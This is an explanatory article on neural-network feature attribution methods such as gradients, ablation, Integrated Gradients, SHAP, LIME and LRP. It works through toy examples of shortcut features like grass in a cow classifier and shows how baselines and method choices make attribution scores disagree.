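# What feature attribution shows about overweighted features in neural networks, and what it leaves unexplained

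## Features, weights and the three questions about a prediction

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a trained neural network's output. If a network labels a photograph "horse", an attribution method gives every pixel or region a score, and the largest scores mark the places that contributed most to the label. Engineers use the scores to check whether a network depends on the right things. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects cases in which a model gave something more weight than its builders wanted. Image classifiers relied on photographers' tags in the corner of the picture, pneumonia models depended on hospital identifiers, and a model of sheet-metal quality used the speed of production and neglected the forces applied to the metal.

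### Training, testing and shift

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, passes them through layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps, and outputs a score for each possible label. The multipliers are among the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. To set their values, engineers assemble a training set (examples with the right answers attached) and choose a loss, a number measuring how wrong the network's answers are. They then run gradient descent, which repeatedly works out which way to nudge each parameter to lower the loss and takes a small step that way. The engineers therefore control the procedure but have much less say over its result. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

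Engineers measure a trained network's accuracy on a test set, which holds examples kept out of training. High test accuracy is reassuring only if those examples resemble the data the network will meet in use. A difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 photographs from twenty camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat) in the American Southwest, and trained an animal classifier on pictures from ten of them. The classifier got 19% of the animals wrong on new pictures from the same ten cameras, and 41% wrong on pictures from nine cameras absent from training, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, so much of the gap remained even with most of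 the background removed.

### Features and their scores

A feature is anything a prediction can depend on. An input feature is a pixel, a word or a column in a table. An internal feature may be a neuron, which is one of the units that compute the network's intermediate numbers, or a direction in the network's activations, which is a particular pattern across many neurons.

An attribution score measures how much one feature contributed to one output, and it needs a point of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains this need by how people assign blame, which is by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. In a network, a baseline input represents the cause's absence. For object recognition, the paper suggests an all-black image.

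A local score concerns one prediction, such as the refusal of one customer's loan, and a global score concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. One way to get a global score is to average the sizes of the local scores and ignore their signs, as *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) does. If the signs were kept, a feature that pushes half the predictions up and the other half down could have scores that average to zero. But ignoring them means the global score no longer shows which way the feature pushed, and averaging hides which examples it affected.

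Local and global attribution scores both describe the model, which may not match the world. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) distinguishes an engineer who wants to know what a particular model depends on from a biologist who ranks genes to learn about a disease. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish four senses of "importance". A feature may be statistically associated with an outcome, improve the best achievable prediction, cause the outcome, or change the output of a given prediction function, and it can be important in one sense but not another. The last sense, which they call functional relevance, underlies gradient-based attribution. Its definition refers only to the function, not to a distribution of data. A feature is globally irrelevant if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. It is locally irrelevant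 at an input if changing it has no effect on the output within some small region around that input. Global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, but a feature with no effect near one photograph may have a large effect elsewhere.

### A score for "cow"

Suppose a network's score for the label "cow" depends on two features. One is shape, equal to 1 if the picture contains a cow-like outline and 0 if it does not. The other is grass, equal to 1 or 0 in the same way. The score is

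cow score = 1 × shape + 3 × grass.

A photograph of a cow in a meadow has both features at 1 and scores 4. The baseline is a blank picture, which has both features at 0 and scores 0. Shape contributes 1 of the 4 points and grass contributes 3, so grass accounts for three quarters of the score. In a simple weighted sum like this one, multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value is enough to attribute the score, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect these products to debug predictions. Deep networks need more complicated formulas.

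If the cow is on a beach instead, shape is 1, grass is 0 and the score drops to 1. An empty meadow scores 3. A network that applies the label "cow" to anything above 2 therefore labels the empty meadow "cow" and misses the cow on the beach. Beery and colleagues printed a similar pair of real photographs. The commercial tagging service Clarifai gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

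The beach photograph also shows that the choice of baseline can hide the cause of a network's failure. Measured against the blank picture, grass contributes nothing to the score, because grass is 0 in both, even though the network failed because the grass was missing. The cause becomes visible when the same network's score is measured against an empty meadow, where shape contributes +1 and grass contributes −3. Global scores similarly depend on the choice of data. Over ten photographs, of which eight show grass and five show a cow, the average contribution against the blank baseline is 2.4 for grass and 0.5 for shape, but a different set of photographs would give different averages.

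Grass in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails where the model is meant to work. Shortcuts often arise from confounders, which are variables that influence both a feature and the label and so make the feature predictive even though it does not cause the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds. A bird's build and abilities influence where it lives and also determine which of the two kinds it is. They are therefore the confounder, and they make the water in the background predictive. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the shortcut itself, but the survey advises against this. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature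 and the bird would be the distraction.

Real networks usually rely less heavily on a single feature than the toy example does. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means removing a feature, or setting it to a fixed value, and measuring how the output changes. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) did this with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes of object. When they cut out the objects and placed them on plain or noise backgrounds, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. When they instead removed the object and filled the hole with plausible scenery, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. They also pasted objects into backgrounds from less and less related classes, and accuracy declined steadily in all 35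 models, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. So these models relied mainly on the object, but the background also affected their predictions.

### Three questions about one prediction

Someone who sees the empty meadow labelled "cow" may ask why, and the word covers at least three different requests.

One question is which feature moved the output. In the meadow example it was grass. Feature attribution is meant to answer this question. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as a test-time method that quantifies the influence of input features on a trained model's output without changing the model's parameters. Whether a given method answers correctly is a separate and serious issue.

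Another question is which steps inside the network led from the grass to the label. Imagine two networks that both compute the cow score above. In one, a neuron that responds to grass feeds the "cow" output directly. In the other, grass first activates a neuron for farm scenes, which raises the scores for cows, sheep and tractors together. Grass gets 3 points of attribution in both, but an engineer would have to repair them in different places. Attribution can partly answer this question if the engineer scores internal features as well as pixels. Zhang and colleagues call this component attribution, and show that it uses the same basic techniques as scoring inputs, such as changing something and watching the output, taking gradients, or fitting a simple linear model. They add that input scores might show no reliance on a sensitive attribute while neuron scores identify a group of neurons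 that encodes a biased pattern. A list of important neurons still doesn't fully explain the steps, because it doesn't show what each neuron computes or what it passes on.

Similar mistakes can arise through different steps. Bersch and colleagues found this with their pasted images when they looked inside a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches, gathers information from them into one summary vector, and classifies the image from that vector. For many of the misclassified images, few patches showed any sign of the object. For others, many patches pointed to the right class, but the summary vector lost that information on the way to the output. Both are errors under a mismatched background, but they suggest different remedies.

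The remaining question is how training gave grass its coefficient of 3. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the kind of explanation that would answer it. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on such a collection learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels because it can reach a low training error that way. This explanation depends on how people selected the photographs and what quantity the training minimised, and the expression 1 × shape + 3 × grass contains neither. If an engineer had typed in the 3 by hand, grass would still account for three quarters of the meadow cow's score. Feature attribution does not address how training set the coefficient, for reasons that extend beyond this toy example.

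Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make much the same distinction, between asking why a model gave a certain output on a certain input and asking why it developed the behaviour. They object that much interpretability research addresses only the first question. Even work that traces the internal steps in detail, they argue, mostly describes what a finished model computes and leaves open why those computations developed. Explaining that development requires other evidence, such as copies of the network saved during training, or training-data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on the trained model's behaviour. The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, train the network again and compare the two results.

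### What "weight" means

Engineers often call a network's parameters its "weights", which causes confusion when someone says that a network gives grass too much weight. In the cow score the two senses nearly coincide, since the coefficient 3 is both a parameter and a measure of influence, but the match depends on the units. If the network measured grass from 0 to 100, the coefficient would be 0.03 and grass would still contribute 3 points to the meadow cow. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) deliberately creates the same effect in an artificial version of the cows-and-camels problem. The animal features are a hundred times smaller in scale than the background features, so a model that classifies by the animal alone needs large coefficients. Reading those coefficients as influence would overrate the animal a hundredfold relative to the background.

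In a deep network, no single parameter is "the weight of grass", because a patch of grass affects the output through millions of paths. Even if the grass feature passed through only one intermediate neuron on its way to the cow score, the first connection might multiply it by 0.5 and the second by 6, or the first by 30 and the second by 0.1. Both versions multiply grass by 3, but neither contains a parameter equal to 3. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that different sets of parameter values can yield the same function, and that training may arrive at either set depending on where it started. They conclude that an attribution method should give identical scores to networks that compute the same function.

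When people call a feature overweighted, they usually mean its influence on the output. A more exact word is reliance, which is how much the output changes when only that feature changes. Adding grass to a picture raises the cow score by 3 whether or not the picture contains a cow, and that would still be true if the effect were spread over a million parameters. Judging whether the model relies on grass too much requires a standard for how much it should, as well as a measurement of how much it does.

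## How attribution scores are computed

Measuring reliance was easy for the cow score, because grass adds 3 points whether or not the picture contains a cow. In most networks the effect of one feature depends on the others, and attribution methods can then give different answers about the same prediction. A function of two features is enough to show this. Imagine a horse classifier that depends on two marks in the corner of a photograph: the photographer's name, x₁, and a web address below it, x₂. Each runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully visible), and the score for "horse" is

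f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

ReLU, a non-linear step in many networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and changes negative numbers to 0. With neither mark, the expression in brackets is 1 and the score is 1 − 1 = 0. With one mark, the expression is 0 and the score is 1. With both marks, the expression is −1, which ReLU changes to 0, so the score is still 1. Either mark is enough for a full score, so the marks are redundant. The photograph to explain has both marks, so x = (1, 1), and the baseline has neither, so x′ = (0, 0). Their scores differ by 1, and an attribution method has to divide that 1 between the marks.

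### Gradients

The gradient for feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly. It suits the question of what a small nudge to the feature would do. It is also cheap, because a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all the input features at once. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

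gradient × input score = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The gradient of the cow score with respect to grass is 3 in every picture, so it measures how sensitive the score is to grass, not how much grass contributes in a given picture. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 3 for the meadow and 0 for the beach, which are the contributions worked out earlier. For a curved function the product is less reliable, because it assumes that the slope at one photograph stays the same all the way down to an input of zero.

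That assumption fails for the two marks. At (1, 1) the expression inside ReLU is −1. Fading one mark by a tenth makes it −0.9, ReLU still returns 0, and the score stays at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, which makes both products 0. This is called saturation, and it also occurs where a function is nearly flat. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematical assumptions behind attribution methods, gives the example 1 − e^(−5x). The function rises from 0 to about 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at x = 1 is about 0.034.

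SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. This makes image maps less speckled, but they still show sensitivity. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes gradient × input for language models as multiplying those numbers by the gradient of some target, such as the log-probability of the model's response.

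### Ablation and permutation importance

Ablation suits a more direct question: how much does the output fall if the feature is gone? The score is

ablation score = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced by a reference value).

For images, engineers usually slide a patch across the picture and record how much the network's output drops at each position. This procedure, called occlusion, works without access to the network's internals but requires a separate run for each position.

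Removing the photographer's name leaves (0, 1), which still scores 1, so the drop is 0. Removing the web address leaves (1, 0), and the drop is again 0. Removing both takes the score from 1 to 0. An engineer who ablated one mark at a time would conclude that the classifier ignores both, when they determine its whole output. Ablating features one at a time can miss redundant features because whichever one remains is enough to maintain the output. Removing features in groups would reveal them, but d features form 2^d groups, which is more than a million for twenty features. In a photograph, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, the engineer has to guess which groups to try.

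There is also no neutral way to remove part of an image. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, varied the shape and size of the removed patch and what filled it, using a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. Water looks dark in these images, so filling a patch with the image's darkest value, a standard choice, can add evidence of water when the aim is to remove information. When they used random noise, the network labelled the altered patches as water regardless of what had been there. Patch size also affected the scores. A large square over a narrow river branch gave the branch a different score from a segment that followed its banks, because the square's score also reflected the surrounding land.

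Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026), in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*, tried to avoid replacement values. They left the image unchanged, reset the first-layer parameters attached to a pixel to their values from before training, and used the change in output as the pixel's score. The method was competitive on two collections of 28-by-28-pixel images, although Shapley values did best on one and Integrated Gradients on the other. The networks had only four layers, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

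Permutation importance applies the same idea to a whole dataset. It shuffles one feature's values among the examples, so that each example receives the value of some other example, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

permutation importance = average loss after shuffling feature i − average loss before.

Suppose half the photographs in a large test set show horses and carry both marks, and the other half carry neither mark. The classifier is perfect on this set. Shuffling the photographer's name across the set doesn't change the scores of the horse pictures, because they still carry the web address. But about half of the other pictures gain the name, and their score rises from 0 to 1. The mean squared error rises from 0 to about 0.25, so permutation importance detects the classifier's use of the name, which ablation at (1, 1) missed. Permutation importance would have missed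 it too if every picture in the test set had carried both marks.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it in the paper that proposed the all-black baseline for images. The score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. The integral averages the feature's gradient along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's total change from the baseline. The resulting score measures how much of the rise in the output came from that feature as all the features changed together.

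For the two marks, the line runs through the points (α, α), where the expression inside ReLU is 1 − 2α. The expression is positive when α is below 0.5, where each mark's gradient is 1, and negative when α is above 0.5, where each gradient is 0. Each mark's average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the mark's change of 1 gives a score of ½.

The two scores add up to 1, the full difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the baseline. This property is called completeness. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output rises with α at any point on the line is the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times that feature's gradient. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total rise, f(x) − f(x′). The integral splits into one integral per feature, and each of these is that feature's Integrated Gradients score.

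In practice, software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tabular data, uses 50 steps and takes the gradient at the end of each. For the two marks, only 24 of the 50 gradients would equal 1. At the twenty-fifth, the expression is exactly 0, where software usually sets the slope of ReLU to 0. Each mark would then score 0.48, and the total would be 0.96, slightly off because of numerical error. With a baseline of zero and a single step taken at the photograph itself, the method reduces to gradient × input, and both scores return to 0.

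Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it fixes only the total, so a method could give the full point to the web address and still be complete. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that a method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. The proof does not rule out that such a method sometimes succeeds.

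### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper on how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

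The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before feature i when the features are added in random order. The second is the amount feature i adds when it joins S. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount feature i adds over all possible orders.

The name and the web address can be added in two orders. In either order, the first mark raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each mark ½. Single-feature ablation measures only what a mark adds when it comes second, which is why it found no effect for either one.

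SHAP is a family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values for machine-learning models. Exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^d sets of d features, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible for more than about twenty features. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly. KernelSHAP treats the model as a black box and estimates the values from a sample of sets. GradientSHAP, for neural networks, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines from the data.

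All of these methods need a definition of "absent". An interventional version fills in the missing features from other examples, ignoring how they relate to the features still present. A conditional version averages the model's output over examples that match the features present. The two versions can give opposite answers about whether a model relies on a feature. Suppose a simpler classifier's score equals x₁, so it ignores the web address, and half the photographs carry both marks while the rest carry neither. The average score is ½, and a photograph with both marks scores 1. The interventional version gives the extra ½ to the name and 0 to the address. The conditional version gives each mark ¼, because the name is always present when the address is.

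Researchers disagree about which version is right. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that the interventional version tests the model on combinations that never occur. For finding overweighted features, the interventional version is the better choice, because the conditional one can lead an engineer to investigate a feature that the network doesn't use. But the interventional scores depend on how the network behaves on strange inputs, such as a photograph with an address and no name.

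### LIME

LIME approximates the network near one input with a simple linear model and reports the coefficients of that model. It makes many altered copies of the input with some features removed, runs the network on each, and finds the model g that minimises

Σ over copies z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

Here π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models so that most coefficients stay at zero. The method is suited to finding the weighted sum that best imitates the network near this input.

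There are four possible copies in the example: both marks, the name alone, the address alone, and neither. Their outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Suppose that the weight halves with each mark removed, giving 1, ½, ½ and ¼, and leave out the penalty. The best fit is then

g = 4/9 + ⅓ × name + ⅓ × address.

Each mark scores ⅓. The fitted model gives 10/9 for the original photograph, slightly above the true output of 1, because a linear model can't reproduce a plateau. If the four copies had equal weights, each mark would score ½. As the weights concentrate on the original photograph, the scores shrink towards 0, which is the score ablation gives. LIME can therefore give the marks any score between 0 and ½, depending on how the engineer defines "near".

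KernelSHAP uses the same kind of fit and gives a copy that keeps k of the d features the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The fit must also match the output exactly when all the features are present and when none are. The coefficients then equal the Shapley values, which are ½ for each of the two marks.

Raw LIME and SHAP scores may not be comparable in size, even for the same prediction. In the experiments in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), SHAP values are in units of probability, while LIME coefficients are changes per standard deviation of the training data. The study compares sizes only after dividing each score by the sum of the absolute scores.

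### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. It calls the quantity it passes back relevance. Each neuron hands its relevance to the neurons or inputs below it, in proportion to what they contributed to it. With the epsilon rule, feature or neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ,

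where xᵢ is its activation, wᵢⱼ is the parameter connecting it to neuron j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the relevance of that neuron. For the meadow cow, shape contributed 1 and grass contributed 3 to a score of 4. If ε is 0, they receive 4 × ¼ = 1 and 4 × ¾ = 3, as before.

The small number ε matters when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, their sum is 0.01, and the rule without ε assigns them 500 and −499. With ε at 0.1, they receive about 45.5 and −45.4. These scores are less extreme, but they add up to about 0.09 instead of 1, because ε absorbs the rest. The epsilon rule therefore gives up some completeness for stability.

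For the two marks, the network's last step subtracts the ReLU neuron's output from the constant 1. At (1, 1) the neuron outputs 0, so the constant accounts for the entire score and receives all the relevance. None passes back to the neuron, so both marks score 0. Gradient × input gave the same scores, as expected. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) cites a proof that LRP without ε is identical to gradient × input in networks whose only non-linear step is ReLU. Sarpong and Commey state the result only for networks without added constants.

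Other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. Koenen and Wright found that LRP with one common setting changed every negative score to 0, so features that lowered the prediction disappeared from the explanation. LRP variants adapted to language models are still in use. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested two of them on 60 errors made by language models. Masking the tokens with the highest LRP scores shifted the model away from the wrong token in every case, while plain gradients failed in some cases.

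### Scores for internal features

The same calculations work for neurons and other internal features. The exact method is a form of ablation: run the network on the input of interest, replace one feature's activation with its value from a comparison input, and record how the output changes. Each feature needs a run of its own, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the changes together from gradients. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the score of internal feature H is

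s(H) = [h(b) − h(s)] × ∂ℓ/∂H, evaluated at b.

Here b is the input of interest, s is the comparison input, h(b) and h(s) are the feature's activations on each, and ℓ is the output under study. In a language model, ℓ might be the difference between the scores of two possible next words. Replacing h(s) with 0 gives activation × gradient, the equivalent of gradient × input for internal features. The formula also applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

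The horse classifier has one internal neuron, the ReLU. Its activation is 0 with both marks and 1 with neither, and the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to it is −1. With the unmarked photograph as the baseline, attribution patching assigns the neuron the full point, (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, even though the gradients of both marks are 0. Those gradients are 0 because the plateau lies between the marks and the neuron, while the step from neuron to output is a simple subtraction. Activation × gradient would have given the neuron 0 × (−1) = 0, although it affects this prediction by being inactive.

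Attribution patching is an approximation, and it fails where the output changes nonlinearly with the neuron's activation. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as in Integrated Gradients, makes the estimate less dependent on the slope at a single point but requires more backward passes.

### Why the methods disagree

The scores for the two marks differ from method to method, even though every method so far has been applied to the same function at the same input and the arithmetic is correct.

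| Method | Name | Address | Sum | What produces the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 | The slope at (1, 1) alone |
| Ablation, one mark at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | Removal while the other mark remains |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | 0 | The constant takes all the relevance |
| LIME with the weights above | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | The weighting of altered copies |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 | A straight line from (0, 0) |
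| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 | An average over both orders of arrival |

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices built into a method, which users often don't notice. One is the value function, which defines the model's output when some features are absent. The interventional and conditional Shapley values differed because they use different value functions. Another choice is the reference, or baseline. A third is the perturbation distribution, which determines which altered inputs count as nearby. Changing it moved LIME's coefficients between 0 and ½. A fourth is the conservation rule, which determines how LRP splits relevance at each neuron.

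The remaining choice is the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the name fades in fully before the web address appears. The input then moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and on to (1, 1). All of the rise happens on the first segment, so the name scores 1 and the address 0. These scores are just as complete as ½ and ½, and come from the same network, input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line partly because it treats interchangeable features alike. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns what people want from an explanation and can't be derived from the network.

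Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share these choices. They advise first checking that both methods score the same output and the same features, then comparing their baselines and value functions, and then estimating each method's numerical error. They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks. This advice is sound for comparing methods but less useful to an engineer who has two conflicting heatmaps of one photograph and must decide which feature to investigate. The engineer can decide which change to the input matters and choose a method that measures its effect. If the engineer worries that either mark alone could produce a false "horse", for example, a score for removing one mark while the other stays is the wrong measurement.

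### How much they disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often found that these methods disagreed. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and 24 thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

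The team then applied six methods to the same predictions: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The data covered criminal defendants (seven features each), loan applicants (twenty features each), news articles and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression and decision-tree ensembles to neural networks. The team used the interviews to define six measures of agreement, including the share of top features two methods had in common, the share that also had the same rank, and the correlation between whole rankings.

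For the neural network on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions, so features high on one list tended to be low on the other. Agreement on the top five features looked somewhat better, but that measure is lenient here because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. On news articles, the comparison covered the top eleven words, and most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of them at the same rank.

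For photographs, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Part of this difference may come from the methods themselves, since each comparison used a different pair of methods, but ranking many thousands of pixels also leaves far more room for disagreement than ranking a few segments.

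On the defendant data, the methods agreed and disagreed as their formulas would suggest. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which measure contributions, consistently agreed with each other. So did the gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivities, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on the same data, found similar disagreement, and argued that it comes mainly from differences in how methods measure an effect and much less from some methods being worse than others. The study by Krishna and colleagues can't settle whether they are right, because it measured agreement without knowing the right answer, and two methods that agree may both be misleading. It does show that practitioners had little basis for choosing between methods. In a follow-up survey, 86% of responses about resolving disagreements described an arbitrary rule, such as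 picking a favourite method, or said the respondent didn't know what to do.

### How the baseline changes which feature looks heavy

Koenen and Wright isolated the effect of the baseline by generating artificial data from a known formula:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise.

X₁ and X₂ have the same spread, but X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2. A ReLU network was trained on 2,000 examples, and the methods were applied to 1,000 more. The gradient for both features was close to 1, as the formula implies. Gradient × input, which uses an implicit baseline of zero, should therefore give X₂ an average score of about 2. Using each feature's average as the baseline for Integrated Gradients shifted the scores for X₂ downwards.

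The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose the network has learned the formula perfectly and receives an input with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. Against a baseline of zero, X₁ scores 1 and X₂ scores 2, so X₂ appears to have twice the weight. Against the average, X₁ still scores 1, but X₂ scores 0 because its value is average. The gradient is the same for both. The network relies on both features equally, in the sense that raising either by 1 raises the output by 1. An engineer would use the zero baseline to find what produced the whole prediction, and the average to find what made it unusual.

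When features interact, the baseline can also change how credit is divided between them. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁ × x₂, which would describe a horse classifier that needs both marks. At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each mark ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), which already contains the name, the name scores 0 and the web address scores 1. Under the original function, where one mark is enough, the output at that baseline is already 1, so both marks score 0. An engineer who used another picture by the same photographer as the baseline could therefore get scores of 0 for both marks.

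Averaging over many baselines keeps the score from depending on one arbitrary baseline, but makes it depend on how common the marks are in the data. If half the baselines carry both marks and half carry neither, Integrated Gradients gives each mark 0.5 against the unmarked baselines and 0 against the marked ones, for an average of 0.25. If 90% of the baselines carried both marks, each mark would score only 0.05, although the network would be the same. A shortcut that appears in most of a dataset can therefore seem to have little weight in the network.

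A constant baseline can also cause Integrated Gradients to miss important pixels in photographs. The formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline always scores 0. With an all-black baseline, the black letters of a watermark score 0, however strongly the classifier relies on them. With a white baseline, black letters can have nonzero scores, but white letters score 0. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice of baseline also changed which attribution method performed best in a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the prediction falls.

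## When a feature counts as overweighted

Even after an engineer chooses a method and a baseline, attribution measures only a feature's influence. The 3 points for grass in the cow score don't show whether grass should have contributed 3, 1 or nothing. The standard for that has to come from outside the network, such as from the training data, the data the model will process in use, knowledge of causes, or the law. The same feature in the same network can count as overweighted by one of these standards but not by another.

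### Four standards

Under the predictive standard, a feature is overweighted if the network relies on it more than the most accurate predictor for the training data would. If nearly every cow in the data stands in a pasture, an accurate predictor will make some use of grass. A network can still rely on a feature more than that predictor would, for instance when the feature is easier to extract than a more predictive one. The standard is convenient because engineers can check it with an ordinary test set.

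Under the shift standard, a feature is overweighted if relying on it less would improve the model's performance on the data it will meet in use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier trained on pictures in which a watermark appeared mostly on dogs. Its AUC (the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture) was 0.92 on similar pictures, but 0.79 once the watermark no longer predicted the animal. The engineer has to specify the shift, because a feature that hurts performance under one shift may improve it under another.

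Under the causal standard, a feature is overweighted if it influences the prediction more than its causal connection with the label can justify. This standard depends on what people know about the domain. A model can still use features that don't cause the label, and a diagnostic model should use symptoms, which are effects of the disease. But a model that recommends actions needs more than symptoms. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that treating a symptom can change the model's output without changing the disease.

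The legal or fairness standard limits how much a model may rely on attributes such as sex or race, whether or not they predict the label. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a protected attribute "unduly" affects hiring decisions. What counts as undue is a legal and moral question. If a rule allowed no reliance on an attribute that predicts the label well, a model that followed the rule would underuse that attribute by the predictive standard.

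### A heavy feature that carries no information

The predictive standard looks like the simplest of the four, but a feature can be useless alone and valuable together with another. Suppose y is the quantity to predict and s is a disturbance independent of y. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model receives two features:

x₁ = y + s

x₂ = s

Haufe and colleagues describe a medical case with this structure. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. Here x₁ is the measured blood pressure and x₂ is the part of it due to age.

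With x₂ alone, the best guess is always 0, and the mean squared error is 1, the same as with no features. With x₁ alone, the best linear predictor is x₁/2. Its error is y − (y + s)/2 = (y − s)/2, which has variance ¼ + ¼ = ½. With both features, the best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly, so the error is 0. Dropping x₂ therefore raises the mean squared error from 0 to ½, even though x₂ carries no information about y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it suppresses noise in another feature.

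A feature that carries no information about y by itself can still help predict y, because x₁ depends on both y and s. If x₁ is 3, many combinations of y and s are possible, but learning that s is 2 leaves only y = 1. This makes x₁ a collider, and collider bias is the association that appears between independent causes when their common effect is known. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

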